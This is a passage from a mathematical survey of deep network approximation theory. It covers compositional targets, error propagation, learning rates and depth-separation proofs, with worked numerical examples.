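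This defence answers the objection about continuity but not the one about bits, since the entropy bound also holds for discontinuous methods. Most functions in a smoothness class still need as many bits as before. Suppose a class contains $2^m$ functions so far apart that no approximant is close enough to two of them. Networks described by $m-20$ bits can then approximate at most one in a million of these functions. Yarotsky's earlier theorem shows that even a single smooth function can be hard to approximate. A particular target can be approximated with few bits only if it has some structure beyond smoothness, such as being a composition of simpler functions. *Compositional Approximation Can Strictly Outperform Superpositional Approximation* (Elbrächter and Petersen, 2026) proves that deep networks do better than sums on some classes of this kind, even with encodable weights.

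## Targets that are themselves compositions

Some functions of many variables consist entirely of functions of a few variables. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, use an example with eight inputs:

$$u_i=h_i(x_{2i-1},x_{2i})\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,4,\qquad v_1=h_5(u_1,u_2),\quad v_2=h_6(u_3,u_4),\qquad f=h_7(v_1,v_2).$$

The seven functions form a binary tree. Four of them take two inputs each, two more combine the results in pairs, and the last one produces the output. A deep network can copy this layout by putting a small shallow network in place of each $h$, so each shallow network has to approximate a function of only two variables.

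### Seven small problems instead of one large one

Suppose each of the tree's seven two-variable functions has $r=2$ bounded derivatives and the target error is 0.01. A shallow network with a smooth activation needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ parameters to approximate a function of $d$ variables. For two variables that is $0.01^{-2/2}=100$, so the tree needs about $7\times100=700$ parameters. A generic function of eight variables with the same smoothness needs $0.01^{-8/2}=10^8$. Halving the error doubles the parameter count for the tree and multiplies the count for the generic function by 16. With sixteen variables, the tree has fifteen functions and needs about 1,500 parameters, while a generic function needs $10^{16}$. These figures omit constant factors.

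For a binary tree with $d$ inputs the count is $(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/r}$, so the dimension is now a factor and no longer part of the exponent. Poggio and colleagues extend this to any graph without loops. If the function at node $v$ has $d_v$ inputs and $r_v$ derivatives, the network needs on the order of

$$\sum_v\varepsilon^{-d_v/r_v}$$

parameters. The node with the largest ratio $d_v/r_v$ dominates, so a five-variable function with five derivatives costs about as much as a one-variable function with one. Their example $|x^2-y^2|$ has creases, and a generic two-variable function with bounded slope takes about 10,000 parameters at an error of 0.01. Treated as $|t|$ applied to a polynomial, it takes about 100. The network's graph can be larger than the target's as long as it contains it, although the extra connections add parameters.

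The comparison with $10^8$ needs some care, because that figure is the worst case over all smooth functions of eight variables, and the tree functions are a small part of that class. For a fixed basis, the figure turns out to hold on the tree functions too. Consider the waves

$$R^{-r}\cos(2\pi k\cdot x),$$

where $k$ is a vector of eight integers with length at most $R$. Up to constants, each wave is a tree function. The lower six functions add up the terms $(k_i/R)\,x_i$, and the top one applies $R^{-r}\cos(2\pi Rt)$, whose first $r$ derivatives stay bounded however large $R$ is. This gives about $R^8$ orthogonal functions of norm about $R^{-r}$. By the counting argument used for Barron's class, every space spanned by $n$ fixed functions then has a worst-case error of at least order $n^{-r/8}$, the same as for smooth functions in general.

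These waves do not show a limitation of shallow networks, since each wave varies in only one direction and neurons can align with that direction. For a class of composed functions, Poggio and colleagues give a lower bound of order $2^{-N/(d-1)}$ on the approximation error of shallow networks with $N$ units, and an upper bound of order $N^{-4/d}$ for deep networks. For large $N$ the lower bound is far below the upper bound, so the bounds do not establish a gap between shallow and deep networks.

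### How errors pass up the tree

The figure of 700 parameters assumes that the errors of the seven parts do not build up. Let $g$ approximate an outer function $f$, and let $\tilde h$ approximate an inner function $h$. Then

$$|f(h(x))-g(\tilde h(x))|\le|f(h(x))-f(\tilde h(x))|+|f(\tilde h(x))-g(\tilde h(x))|.$$

The last term is the error of $g$. The term before it measures how much $f$ changes when its input is slightly wrong. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, this term is at most $L$ times the inner error. In *Function approximation by deep networks*, Mhaskar and Poggio (2019) call this the good propagation of errors and prove it for every graph without loops.

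Now suppose that each of the seven approximations has error at most $\delta$, and that moving both inputs of any $h$ by at most $t$ moves its output by at most $Lt$. The error is $\delta$ after the bottom level, $(1+L)\delta$ after the middle one and

$$(1+L+L^2)\,\delta$$

at the output. For $L=1$ each part therefore needs an error of 0.01/3, which takes 300 parameters, or 2,100 in total. For $L=10$ the total is 77,700. In deeper trees the Lipschitz constant matters much more. With thirty levels and $L=2$, the bound multiplies $\delta$ by more than a billion. If an outer function has no Lipschitz constant at all, even one level can do damage. For example, $\sqrt t$ turns an error of 0.0001 at zero into an error of 0.01.

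Dahmen (2025), in *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations*, uses a sharper version of the bound. It multiplies the error of each step by the Lipschitz constant of all the later steps taken together, which can be much smaller than the product of their separate constants. If one later step doubles its input and the next halves it, the pair leaves the error unchanged. A composition can therefore contain steep maps if later ones flatten the result.

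The inequality needs the uniform norm. Suppose the inner function equals 0.3 on half its domain, and $g$ is wrong only on a tiny interval around 0.3. The average error of $g$ is then negligible, but the composition is wrong on half the domain. A uniform bound on the approximation error also bounds the average error, and statisticians have used it this way. Mhaskar and Poggio therefore go too far when they conclude that there is no natural way to use $L^2$ errors here and that the usual statistical split between bias and variance breaks down.

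Without some control of smoothness, the idea of a hierarchical target would be empty. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that every continuous function on the $d$-dimensional cube is a composition of one-variable functions and addition. In a later version by George Lorentz,

$$f(x)=\sum_{q=0}^{2d}\Phi\Bigl(\sum_{p=1}^{d}\varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Bigr).$$

For eight variables this takes 136 inner functions $\varphi_{q,p}$ and 17 uses of $\Phi$. The inner functions can have bounded slope, but $\Phi$ may be only continuous even when $f$ is smooth, and approximating it can then take arbitrarily many parameters. Dahmen therefore requires that each part of a composition depend on few variables and that the Lipschitz constants stay bounded.

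### Transport equations with many parameters

Dahmen applies this to a problem where the composition comes from the equation. A transport equation

$$\partial_tu+a(t,x,y)\cdot\nabla_xu=0,\qquad u(0,x)=u_0(x),$$

describes a substance carried along by a velocity field $a$, such as smoke in the wind. The position $x$ has $m\le3$ coordinates, but the parameter vector $y$, which might describe an uncertain wind, can have many more. Engineers want a cheap approximation of $u$ as a function of $t$, $x$ and $y$ together, so that they do not have to solve the equation again for every $y$.

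For many diffusion problems, the Kolmogorov widths of the solution set fall exponentially, so a linear scheme is good enough, but for transport they fall slowly. If the velocity $a(y)$ depends only on the parameter $y$, the solution is $u_0(x-t\,a(y))$, and a sharp front in $u_0$ moves to a different position for each $y$. A fixed basis must cover all these positions, while a composition only has to compute the shift and then apply $u_0$.

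In general, the solution at a point equals $u_0$ at the place where the particle now at that point started. The path of a particle satisfies

$$z(t)=x+\int_0^ta(s,z(s),y)\,ds.$$

Dahmen cuts the path into short segments, whose composition is the whole path, and computes each segment by repeatedly inserting the current guess for $z$ into the right-hand side. Suppose that the velocity has the form $a=\sum_jy_ja_j(t,x)$ with $d_y$ parameters $y_j$ between $-1$ and 1. The parameters then enter only through multiplication and addition, which deep networks approximate cheaply, and each $a_j$ depends on just $m+1$ variables. To approximate all the paths within $\varepsilon$ up to time $T$, a network needs at most on the order of

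$$d_y\,m^2AT\,Q^{m+1}(\log_2Q)^2$$

weights. Here $Q=e^{LT}/\varepsilon$, while $A$ bounds the speed and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the velocity. An earlier bound for networks, which used only the smoothness $\alpha$ of the solution, was of order $\varepsilon^{-(m+1+d_y)/\alpha}$. With one space dimension, twenty parameters, $\alpha=1$ and an error of 0.01, the earlier bound is $10^{44}$. Dahmen's is about $2\times10^5$ times $e^{2LT}$, apart from constants and logarithms. The bound for the solution $u$ has a somewhat larger exponent, which depends on how well compositions approximate $u_0$ but not on $d_y$.

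The factor $e^{LT}$ can make the bound grow exponentially with the dimension $d_y$. If all twenty fields $a_j$ are about equally large, $L$ grows in proportion to $d_y$. With $L=20$ and $T=1$, the factor $e^{2LT}$ is about $2\times10^{17}$. The bound is useful only when the fields shrink quickly along the list or when $T is short. The velocity must also have a compositional structure to begin with. Dahmen points out that if the velocity can be any function of $y$ with bounded slope, then essentially so can the solution, and no stable method avoids the curse of dimensionality. The theorem shows that solutions inherit compositional structure from the data of the problem, much as classical theorems show that they inherit smoothness.

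Bensalah and colleagues use compositions for such sets of solutions when only computed samples are available. They place the solutions in a linear space of dimension $N$, store the first $n$ coefficients of each solution, and compute the others with polynomials. They calculate these coefficients one after another, because a later coefficient is often a complicated function of the stored ones alone but a simple function of the stored ones and a few already computed. This reduces the number of stored coefficients, but the error cannot fall below the Kolmogorov width for dimension $N$, so a problem with slowly falling widths still needs a large $N$.

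### Learning a composition from noisy data

If a hierarchical target takes fewer parameters, it should also take fewer data. In 2020 Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved this for the standard regression problem, in which a method receives $n$ noisy values of $f$ at random points and has to estimate $f$. The target is a composition $g_q\circ\cdots\circ g_0$. Each component of $g_i$ depends on at most $t_i$ variables and has smoothness $\beta_i$. Up to logarithmic factors, suitable ReLU networks have an expected squared error of order

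$$\max_i\,n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)},\qquad\beta_i^*=\beta_i\prod_{j>i}\min(\beta_j,1),$$

and no other estimator has a better rate in the worst case. The minimum with 1 comes from the propagation of errors. An outer function like $\sqrt t$, with smoothness $\tfrac12$, magnifies small inner errors and so halves the effective smoothness of the functions inside it. A very smooth outer function passes inner errors on at best unchanged in order, so it does not raise the effective smoothness.

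With two derivatives everywhere, the squared error from $n$ samples shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$ for the tree on eight variables and as $n^{-1/3}$ for a generic function of eight variables. Apart from constants and logarithms, a squared error of $10^{-4}$ takes a million samples for the tree and a trillion for the generic function.

Schmidt-Hieber's networks have weights of absolute value at most 1, only about $\log n$ layers and few nonzero weights, so their parameters are encodable and the gain does not come from storing information in the weights' digits. In 2021 Michael Kohler and Sophie Langer showed that fully connected networks reach similar rates without requiring most weights to be zero. Both results apply to networks that fit the data nearly as well as any network of their size can, but do not cover how to find them.

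Schmidt-Hieber also proved a lower bound for wavelets. His targets have the form $h(x_1+\dots+x_d)$, where $h$ is a function of one variable with smoothness $\beta\le1$. Networks reach the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ on them, and a wavelet series can do no better than

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

With $d=8$ and $\beta=1$ the exponents are $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac15$. The wavelets do worse because they are narrow in every direction, while the target varies in only one. At width $2^{-j}$, a suitable $h$ gives about $2^{jd}$ wavelet coefficients whose squares are about $2^{-j(2\beta+d)}$. Including a coefficient in the estimate adds noise of order $1/n$, and omitting it adds its square to the error. At the width where the two are equal, $2^j=n^{1/(2\beta+d)}$, the total error is $2^{jd}/n$, which is the stated rate. Knowing the target in advance would not help in choosing the coefficients.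 But a shallow network whose neurons all point in the direction $(1,\dots,1)$ suits these targets, so the result shows a weakness of wavelets and gives no evidence about depth.

Other lower bounds apply to all linear estimators, such as kernel regression and smoothing splines, which predict a weighted sum of the observed values with weights that depend only on the sample points. The squared error of such an estimator is a convex function of the target, plus a noise term that does not depend on the target. Its worst-case error over a class of targets is therefore the same as over all mixtures of functions in the class. A mixture of two compositions is generally not a composition of the same kind, so a linear estimator's worst-case error on compositions is the same as on a much larger class.

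In 2019 Taiji Suzuki proved that deep networks attain the optimal rate on Besov classes, up to logarithms, while linear estimators do not if the derivatives are large only on small regions. For functions on a square with three derivatives in $L_1$, the squared error from $n$ samples falls as $n^{-3/4}$ for networks and at best as $n^{-2/3}$ for linear estimators. In the same year Masaaki Imaizumi and Kenji Fukumizu published a similar result for functions that are smooth except for jumps across smooth curves or surfaces. In the plane, with two derivatives for both the pieces and the curves, networks reach $n^{-2/3}$. A projection onto $N$ fixed basis functions resolves details of width about $N^{-1/2}$, so a jump along a curve leaves a squared error of about $N^{-1/2}$. Noise adds $N/n$, so the best choice is $N=n^{2/3}$, which gives a rate of only $n^{-1/3}$.

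Sums whose terms are chosen to fit the target also beat linear estimators on these classes. Wavelet estimators that keep only the large coefficients reach Suzuki's rate up to logarithmic factors. Curvelets, which are elongated waves at many angles, do the same for functions on the plane that jump across smooth curves. The comparisons with linear estimators therefore show again that adapting to the target helps, but they do not isolate the effect of composition.

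### Sums and compositions with equally many bits

To isolate it, Elbrächter and Petersen compare compositions with sums from any dictionary in a large family, and they give both sides the same number of bits. For a class of square-integrable functions they define three rates. The superpositional rate is the best exponent that any dictionary can reach with $M$ terms, under the same polynomial limit on the search as before and with coefficients of at most polynomial size. The Riesz rate is the best exponent when the entries $\varphi_i$ must also have norm 1 and satisfy

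$$\Bigl\|\sum_ia_i\varphi_i\Bigr\|^2\ge c\sum_i a_i^2$$

for some $c>0$. This condition, a lower Riesz bound, prevents large terms from cancelling. An orthonormal basis satisfies it with $c=1$. A dictionary with pairs of almost identical entries does not, because their difference is nearly zero although the squared coefficients add up to 2. The network rate is the best exponent for ReLU networks with $M$ nonzero, encodable weights.

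In all three cases an approximant takes about $M$ bits to encode, up to logarithmic factors, so metric entropy bounds the rates. On many classical function classes some dictionary reaches that bound, and networks can at best match it. Networks can achieve a faster rate than dictionaries only on classes whose functions share little that a linear combination could reuse.

Nearly orthogonal functions are of this kind. A $d$-dimensional space has only $d$ exactly orthogonal directions, but it contains at least $e^{d\eta^2/2}$ directions whose cosines with one another are at most $\eta$ in size. In 10,000 dimensions with $\eta=0.1$, that is about $5\times10^{21}$ directions, all within six degrees of being perpendicular. Elbrächter and Petersen consider classes that contain, for every large $m$, a set $V_m$ with three properties:

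- $V_m$ has at least $2^{m^a}$ members, for some fixed $a>0$.
- Every member has norm $m^{-\mu}$.
- The cosine between any two members is at most a constant times $m^{-\nu}$.

They prove that the Riesz rate of such a class is at most

$$\frac12+\frac\mu\nu.$$

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that $M$ terms achieve an error of $M^{-\gamma}$ with a larger exponent $\gamma$. If $m$ is slightly larger than $M^{1/\nu}$, the cosines between elements of $V_m$ are below $1/M$, and the norms of these elements exceed the error by more than a factor of $\sqrt M$. Each approximant therefore points almost in the direction of its target. Discarding some of the targets leaves approximants whose pairwise cosines are also below $1/M$.

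By the Riesz condition, the absolute values of the coefficients in a normalised $M$-term sum add up to at most $\sqrt{M/c}$, so the sum has a cosine of at least $\sqrt{c/M}$ with one of its terms. The number of dictionary entries is polynomial in $M$, while the number of approximants grows faster than any polynomial. Some entry therefore has a cosine of at least $\sqrt{c/M}$ with more than a polynomial number of approximants. If the approximants were orthogonal, their squared cosines with that entry would add up to at most 1, so at most $M/c$ of them could have a cosine that large. They are only nearly orthogonal, but this changes the bound by at most a constant factor, so there is still a contradiction.

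Networks can produce such sets by composing rows of hats. If $[0,1]$ is divided into $m$ cells and some of them are chosen, the function $f_a$ has a hat of height 1 in each chosen cell and is zero elsewhere. In a composition of $k$ such functions, each with its own chosen cells, every hat of the inner function acts like the tent map and reproduces the outer function twice. Two of these compositions overlap only where their chosen cells agree at every stage, so their cosine is the product of the overlaps at each stage. For example, if every stage has 100 chosen cells and any two choices share at most 10, going from one stage to five lowers the bound on the cosine from 0.1 to 0.00001, while the number of weights grows only about fivefold.

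Elbrächter and Petersen choose about $m^\alpha$ cells at each stage, with $\alpha<\tfrac12$, so that two different choices share at most $m^\beta$ cells, with $\beta<\alpha$. There are at least $m^{(1/2-\alpha)m^\beta}$ such choices. With $k$ stages, the cosines are at most $2m^{-k(\alpha-\beta)}$, so $\nu=k(\alpha-\beta)$. They then rescale the functions to norm $m^{-\mu}$.

A network needs at most $9m^\alpha$ nonzero weights per stage, and so $C_km^\alpha$ in total for some constant $C_k$. With $M$ weights it can produce every function with $m\le(M/C_k)^{1/\alpha}$ exactly. The functions with larger $m$ have norms of at most order $M^{-\mu/\alpha}$, so zero is a good enough approximation to them. This gives

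$$\text{network rate}\ge\frac\mu\alpha,\qquad\text{Riesz rate}\le\frac12+\frac{\mu}{k(\alpha-\beta)}.$$

Take $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\mu=10$. The network rate is at least 25 for every $k$. The bound on the Riesz rate depends strongly on the number of compositions:

| Stages $k$ | Network rate, at least | Riesz rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 33.8 |
| 2 | 25 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 25 | 3.83 |
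| 100 | 25 | 0.83 |

A gap between the network and the sum can be proved with two stages but not with one. At $k=100$, once the budget is large enough, doubling it divides the network's error by more than 30 million and the sum's error by less than 2. If $\mu=\sqrt k$, the network rate grows without limit as $k$ increases, while the bound on the Riesz rate tends to $\tfrac12$.

The bound covers only dictionaries with a lower Riesz bound, which excludes highly redundant dictionaries such as curvelets. It also excludes the set of all neurons, since neurons with similar weights are almost identical. Elbrächter and Petersen believe the restriction is technical. For shallow ReLU networks on $[0,1]$, a direct count confirms this. The composed function has at least a constant times $m^{\alpha k}$ hats. A network with $M$ neurons has at most $M$ breakpoints, and on a hat without a breakpoint it is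 affine, so it misses at least a quarter of the hat's squared norm. It therefore needs on the order of $m^{\alpha k}$ neurons before its error falls well below $m^{-\mu}$, so its rate is at most $\mu/(\alpha k)$, which is 0.25 in the example with $k=100$.

For arbitrary dictionaries, they have a proof only for an artificial class. It consists of the functions $e_k/\log k$, where $e_1,e_2,\dots$ is an orthonormal sequence and networks can approximate $e_k$ with a size that grows like a power of $\log k$. With logarithms to base 2, an error of 0.01 requires approximating about $2^{100}$ of these functions. A sum needs a dictionary with roughly that many entries, far more than a polynomial search allows. Its error therefore falls more slowly than any negative power of $M$, while the network error falls at least as fast as some negative power of $M$.

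The composed hats are also far from practical targets. With the numbers above, each function is nonzero on only a fraction of about $m^{-60}$ of the interval, where it reaches heights of about $m^{20}$. The guaranteed number of functions in $V_m$ exceeds $m$ only once $m$ is in the tens of billions and the networks have around twenty million weights. The theorem shows that, in principle, compositions can beat a broad family of sums at equal numbers of bits, but it does not estimate the advantage for any function that people want to approximate.

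### Are real targets compositional?

Tomaso Poggio and his co-authors argue that nearly all targets of practical interest have a compositional structure. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function of $d$ variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of polynomially many functions, each with a bounded number of inputs. They prove that every function computable in polynomial time has this property. People and machines recognise images and translate sentences in reasonable time, so the theorem should cover such tasks.

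Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives the construction for real-valued functions. If the inputs and outputs are written in binary at a fixed precision, a computation that takes polynomially many steps unrolls into a circuit of polynomial size whose gates each have at most three inputs. A few neurons can replace each gate. For example, for bits $x$ and $y$, $\sigma(x+y-1)$ computes "and", and $1-x$ computes "not". Every gate returns exactly 0 or 1, so errors do not build up even in a very deep circuit.

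This is a strong existence theorem, but it does not establish the conditions needed for the approximation rates. The circuit receives binary digits, and the map from a real number to its digits is discontinuous, so the circuit is not a tree of functions with moderate Lipschitz constants. The general definition also does not require smoothness. By the theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, every continuous function on the cube satisfies it, including those hardest to approximate in every smoothness class. Poggio and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that compositionality in this generic sense does not guarantee good approximation by deep networks. The figure of 700 parameters for the tree also assumes that each part is smooth and that errors stay under control, and the computability argument justifies neither assumption.

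Compositional sparsity also does not explain why networks learn. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), some polynomial-size circuits compute functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. These functions are also compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues accept that learning needs something more, such as data that contain the intermediate results. Each small function can then be learned separately, which is much easier. They conjecture that this is why language models reason better when they write out their steps.

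Direct evidence from trained networks suggests that some real targets are compositions. Poggio and colleagues trained two five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One used the same filters at every position, as usual, and the other learned separate filters for each position. Both did much better than fully connected networks with two or five layers, so the advantage comes largely from combining small neighbourhoods step by step rather than from sharing filters. That fits a hierarchical target. But a large enough fully connected network contains the same local connections, so the experiment is better evidence about training and generalisation than about how many parameters the target needs. Danhofer and colleagues also cite a study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model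 first formed an internal representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin, so a trained network can compute an answer in stages, at least for that question.

Danhofer and colleagues discuss two alternative explanations of success in high dimensions. The data may lie near a low-dimensional surface, or the target may depend on only a few linear combinations of the inputs. Both make predictions similar to those of compositional structure, so it would not be easy to distinguish the three by measuring learning rates. An error that falls like $n^{-2/3}$ fits the tree of two-variable functions with two derivatives, but it also fits a function with two derivatives on a two-dimensional surface, a one-variable function with bounded slope applied to a single linear combination of the inputs, and an eight-variable function with eight derivatives and no hierarchy.

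## Proofs that shallower networks need far more neurons

A depth separation consists of a function that a small network of one depth computes and a proof that every network of some smaller depth needs far more neurons to approximate it closely. The proof is necessary because a function with a small deep network might also have an equally small shallow one. Its lower bound on the number of neurons must hold for every choice of the shallower network's weights.

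### Counting linear pieces

With one input variable, counting linear pieces is enough. The proof in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* rests on two facts: the sum of a function with $p$ pieces and one with $q$ pieces has at most $p+q$ pieces, and applying a ReLU at most doubles the number. A neuron in the first hidden layer has two pieces. A neuron in the next layer adds up $W$ of these functions and applies the ReLU, so it has at most $4W$ pieces, and each further hidden layer multiplies the bound by $2W$. A network of depth $L$ and width $W$ therefore has at most

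$$(2W)^{L-1}$$

pieces.

The sawtooth $h_k$ alternates between 0 and 1 at the $n=2^k$ points $0,2^{-k},2\cdot2^{-k},\dots$ Suppose a function $g$ has $p$ pieces, and count it as correct at a point if it lies on the same side of $\tfrac12$ as the sawtooth. Each piece crosses $\tfrac12$ at most once, so there are at most $2p$ intervals on which $g$ stays on one side. The intervals with one or two points contain at most $4p$ points altogether. On every other interval the sawtooth alternates while $g$ does not, so $g$ is wrong on at least a third of the points there. The share of wrong points is therefore at least

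$$\frac{n-4p}{3n},$$

which is at least one sixth when $p\le n/8$. To do better, a network of depth $L$ needs a width of more than

$$\tfrac12\cdot2^{(k-3)/(L-1)}.$$

For $k=63$, this is about $5.8\times10^{17}$ at depth 2, 537 million at depth 3, 524,288 at depth 4 and 32 at depth 11. The sawtooth network has width 2 at depth 64.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the argument to the average error over a cube of any dimension. For every $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ neurons that every network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ neurons approximates with an average error of at least $\tfrac1{64}$. The theorem also covers neurons that compute maxima or piecewise polynomials. The exponent 3 comes from allowing polynomials of very high degree, and about $k^2$ layers are enough for ReLU neurons alone.

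Piece counting also applies to smooth targets. On an interval of length $\ell$, any straight line differs from $x^2$ by at least $\ell^2/8$ somewhere, so a piecewise linear function with $p$ pieces has a maximum error of at least $1/(8p^2)$ on $[0,1]$. Reaching an error of $10^{-12}$ therefore requires about 354,000 pieces. A depth-3 network needs a width of at least 298 to produce that many, or about 90,000 parameters if both hidden layers have that width. A network built from 19 compositions of the tent map reaches the same error with 226 parameters.

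For functions of one variable, however, the gap between two fixed depths is never exponential. A shallow network with $(2W)^{L-1}$ neurons can compute any function that a network of depth $L$ and width $W$ can, and for fixed $L$ this number grows only as a power of $W$. An exponential gap between fixed depths must therefore be exponential in the number of variables.

### Targets that vary in every direction

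A neuron in the first hidden layer varies in only one direction, and a depth-2 network is a sum of such neurons. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, contrast this with radial functions, which depend only on the length $|x|$ and so can vary in every direction. A depth-3 network can easily approximate radial functions. Its first hidden layer approximates the squares $x_i^2$, whose sum is $|x|^2$, and its second applies a function of one variable to that sum. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved that a depth-2 network can need exponentially many neurons to approximate a radial function.

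Their proof compares Fourier transforms. They draw the inputs from a distribution with density $\varphi^2$, where $\varphi$ is the Fourier transform of a ball of volume 1, that is, of the function that equals 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. The mean squared error between a network $f$ and a target $g$ is then

$$\int(f\varphi-g\varphi)^2\,dx,$$

and it stays the same if we replace $f\varphi$ and $g\varphi$ by their transforms. Since a neuron is constant in all directions perpendicular to its weight vector, its transform lies on a single line through the origin. Multiplying the neuron by $\varphi$ thickens this line into a tube with the radius $R$ of the ball. The transform of $f\varphi$ therefore vanishes outside $W$ tubes.

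If $g$ is radial, the transform of $g\varphi$ is spread evenly over all directions. At distance $2R$ from the origin, a tube contains only the directions within 30 degrees of its axis, which make up at most $2^{-(d-1)}$ of the sphere, and it contains fewer further out. In 41 dimensions, a billion tubes cover less than a thousandth of the sphere. The network therefore misses almost all of the target's transform beyond $2R$.

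The last step is to find a radial target with a fixed share of its Fourier transform at high frequencies. Eldan and Shamir divide the region between two radii of order $\sqrt d$ into about $d^2$ thin shells and set the target to $+1$ or $-1$ on each, or to zero where $\varphi$ is too small. A single thin shell has enough high frequencies, and with random signs the cross terms between shells cancel on average, so some choice of signs preserves the share. A slightly smoothed version of this target is a depth-3 network with width of order $d^{19/4}$, but every depth-2 network with width at most $ce^{cd}$ approximates it with a mean squared error of at least $c$, for some constant $c>0$. This lower bound holds however large the weights are, even if each neuron has its own activation function.

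Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, found a much shorter proof, at the price of a bound on the weights. The input is a pair of points $x,x'$ on the unit sphere, and the target is

$$\sin(\pi d^3\langle x,x'\rangle).$$

Daniely expands it in polynomials of the inner product. The component of degree $n$ is an even mixture of $N$ orthogonal products, where $N$ is the number of independent spherical harmonics of degree $n$ (the counterparts of sines and cosines on the sphere). A neuron depends on $x$ and $x'$ through only one direction each, so its inner product with the normalised component is at most its own norm divided by $\sqrt N$. For $d=10$ and $n=100$ there are about $6.8\times10^{11}$ harmonics, and $\sqrt N$ is about 820,000. If $A$ is the norm of the part of the target with degree at least $n$, a sum of neurons $g_1,\dots,g_r$ has a squared error of at least

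$$A\Bigl(A-\frac{2}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^r\|g_i\|\Bigr).$$

The bound shows that the total norm of the neurons must be large. It implies that there must be many neurons only if the size of each one is limited, because otherwise a few enormous neurons that nearly cancel could reach the same total. Daniely's theorem shows that even with weights up to $2^d$, a depth-2 network needs $2^{\Omega(d\log d)}$ neurons, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to $d\log d$. A depth-3 network reaches error $\varepsilon$ with width $16\pi d^5/\varepsilon$ and weights of at most $2\pi d^3$.

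*Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) replaces the spheres and the special density with the standard Gaussian distribution. The argument starts from the fact that only the rotational average of a neuron can correlate with a radial target. For the component of even degree $n$, averaging shrinks the possible correlation by the factor $\sqrt{K_n}$, where $K_n$ is the mean of $v_1^n$ over the unit sphere. When $n=d$, this factor is at most $2^{-d/4}$. The theorem covers every radial function with a substantial high-degree part. For the example $\sin(4\pi\sqrt d\,|x|^2)$, with weights of order $d$ and a small fixed error, depth 2 needs a width of order $2^{d/4}/d^2$ and depth 3 a width of order $d^{7/2}$. With all constants set to 1, the depth-2 width overtakes the depth-3 width at around 160 dimensions. The proof assistant Lean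 has checked the proofs of all the paper's theorems.

### An exponential gap at every depth

These methods require the shallow network to have a single hidden layer. For a decade, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower one was 3 or more. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, August 2026) proved such a gap for every pair of adjacent depths.

The construction starts at depth 1, where a network is just an affine function. The first target is

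$$f_0(x)=\max(0,1-|x_1|)$$

with inputs spread uniformly over the cube $(-1,1)^d$. The best affine approximation is the constant $\tfrac12$, with a mean squared error of $\tfrac1{12}$. Each further target $f_j$ consists of $2^d$ tiny copies of $f_{j-1}$, and the inputs are spread evenly over the copies.

Safran places the copies near the $2^d$ vertices of a smaller cube, with coordinates $\pm\tfrac12$, moving each vertex slightly so that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of the moved points. Without this change, the hyperplane $x_1=\tfrac12$ would contain half of the vertices, so the crease of a single neuron could cut through half the copies. No choice of points gives a bound below $d$, since any $d$ points lie on some hyperplane.

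Safran makes the displacement a small linear combination of about $d^3$ randomly chosen parities of the signs of the coordinates, so that a small network can compute it. Each parity is computed with $2d$ neurons, using a zigzag function with flat stretches so that the result does not change near a vertex. Safran then places a copy of $f_{j-1}$ in a cube of half-width $r$ around each moved vertex $q$, with $r$ so small that no hyperplane meets more than $d$ of the cubes.

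A map $S$ with one hidden layer magnifies every small cube back to full size:

$$S(q+ru)=u\qquad\text{for }u\in[-1,1]^d.$$

$S$ subtracts the displacement and the nearest original vertex from its input, then divides by $r$. The composition $f_j=f_{j-1}\circ S$ produces all $2^d$ copies at once and adds one hidden layer with width of order $d^4$.

Now take any network of depth $j+1$ and width $w$. The creases of its first-layer neurons are at most $w$ hyperplanes, and together they meet at most $wd$ of the $2^d$ small cubes. On each of the other cubes, every first-layer neuron is either zero throughout or affine throughout. The whole layer is then an affine map, and it merges with the affine map of the next layer. On that cube the network has effectively lost a layer, and it faces an exact copy of $f_{j-1}$ at depth $j$. Its error on such a cube is therefore at least the lower bound for the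 previous target, so passing from $f_{j-1}$ to $f_j$ multiplies the bound by at least $1-wd/2^d$. For a network of depth $k$ and the target $f_{k-1}$, the mean squared error is at least

$$\frac1{12}\Bigl(1-\frac{wd}{2^d}\Bigr)^{k-1}.$$

In $d$ dimensions, a depth-$k$ network with $w\le2^d/(2d(k-1))$ neurons in each hidden layer has an error of at least $\tfrac1{24}$. A network of depth $k+1$ computes the target exactly with width at most $Cd^4$, where $C$ is a constant. In 40 dimensions, a depth-3 network with a billion neurons in each hidden layer has an error of at least 0.077, while approximating the target by the constant $\tfrac12$ gives an error of 0.083.

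The theorem leaves $C$ unspecified, but the proof allows an estimate. It needs slightly more than $8d^2(d+1)\ln2$ parities, each computed by $2d$ neurons, and another $4d$ neurons for the rest of $S$. For $k=3$ this gives:

| Dimension $d$ | Depth 3: width needed for an error below $\tfrac1{24}$ | Depth 4: width of Safran's network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | more than 13,100 | 1.9 million |
| 30 | more than 8.9 million | 9.3 million |
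| 31 | more than 17.3 million | 10.6 million |
| 40 | more than 6.9 billion | 29 million |

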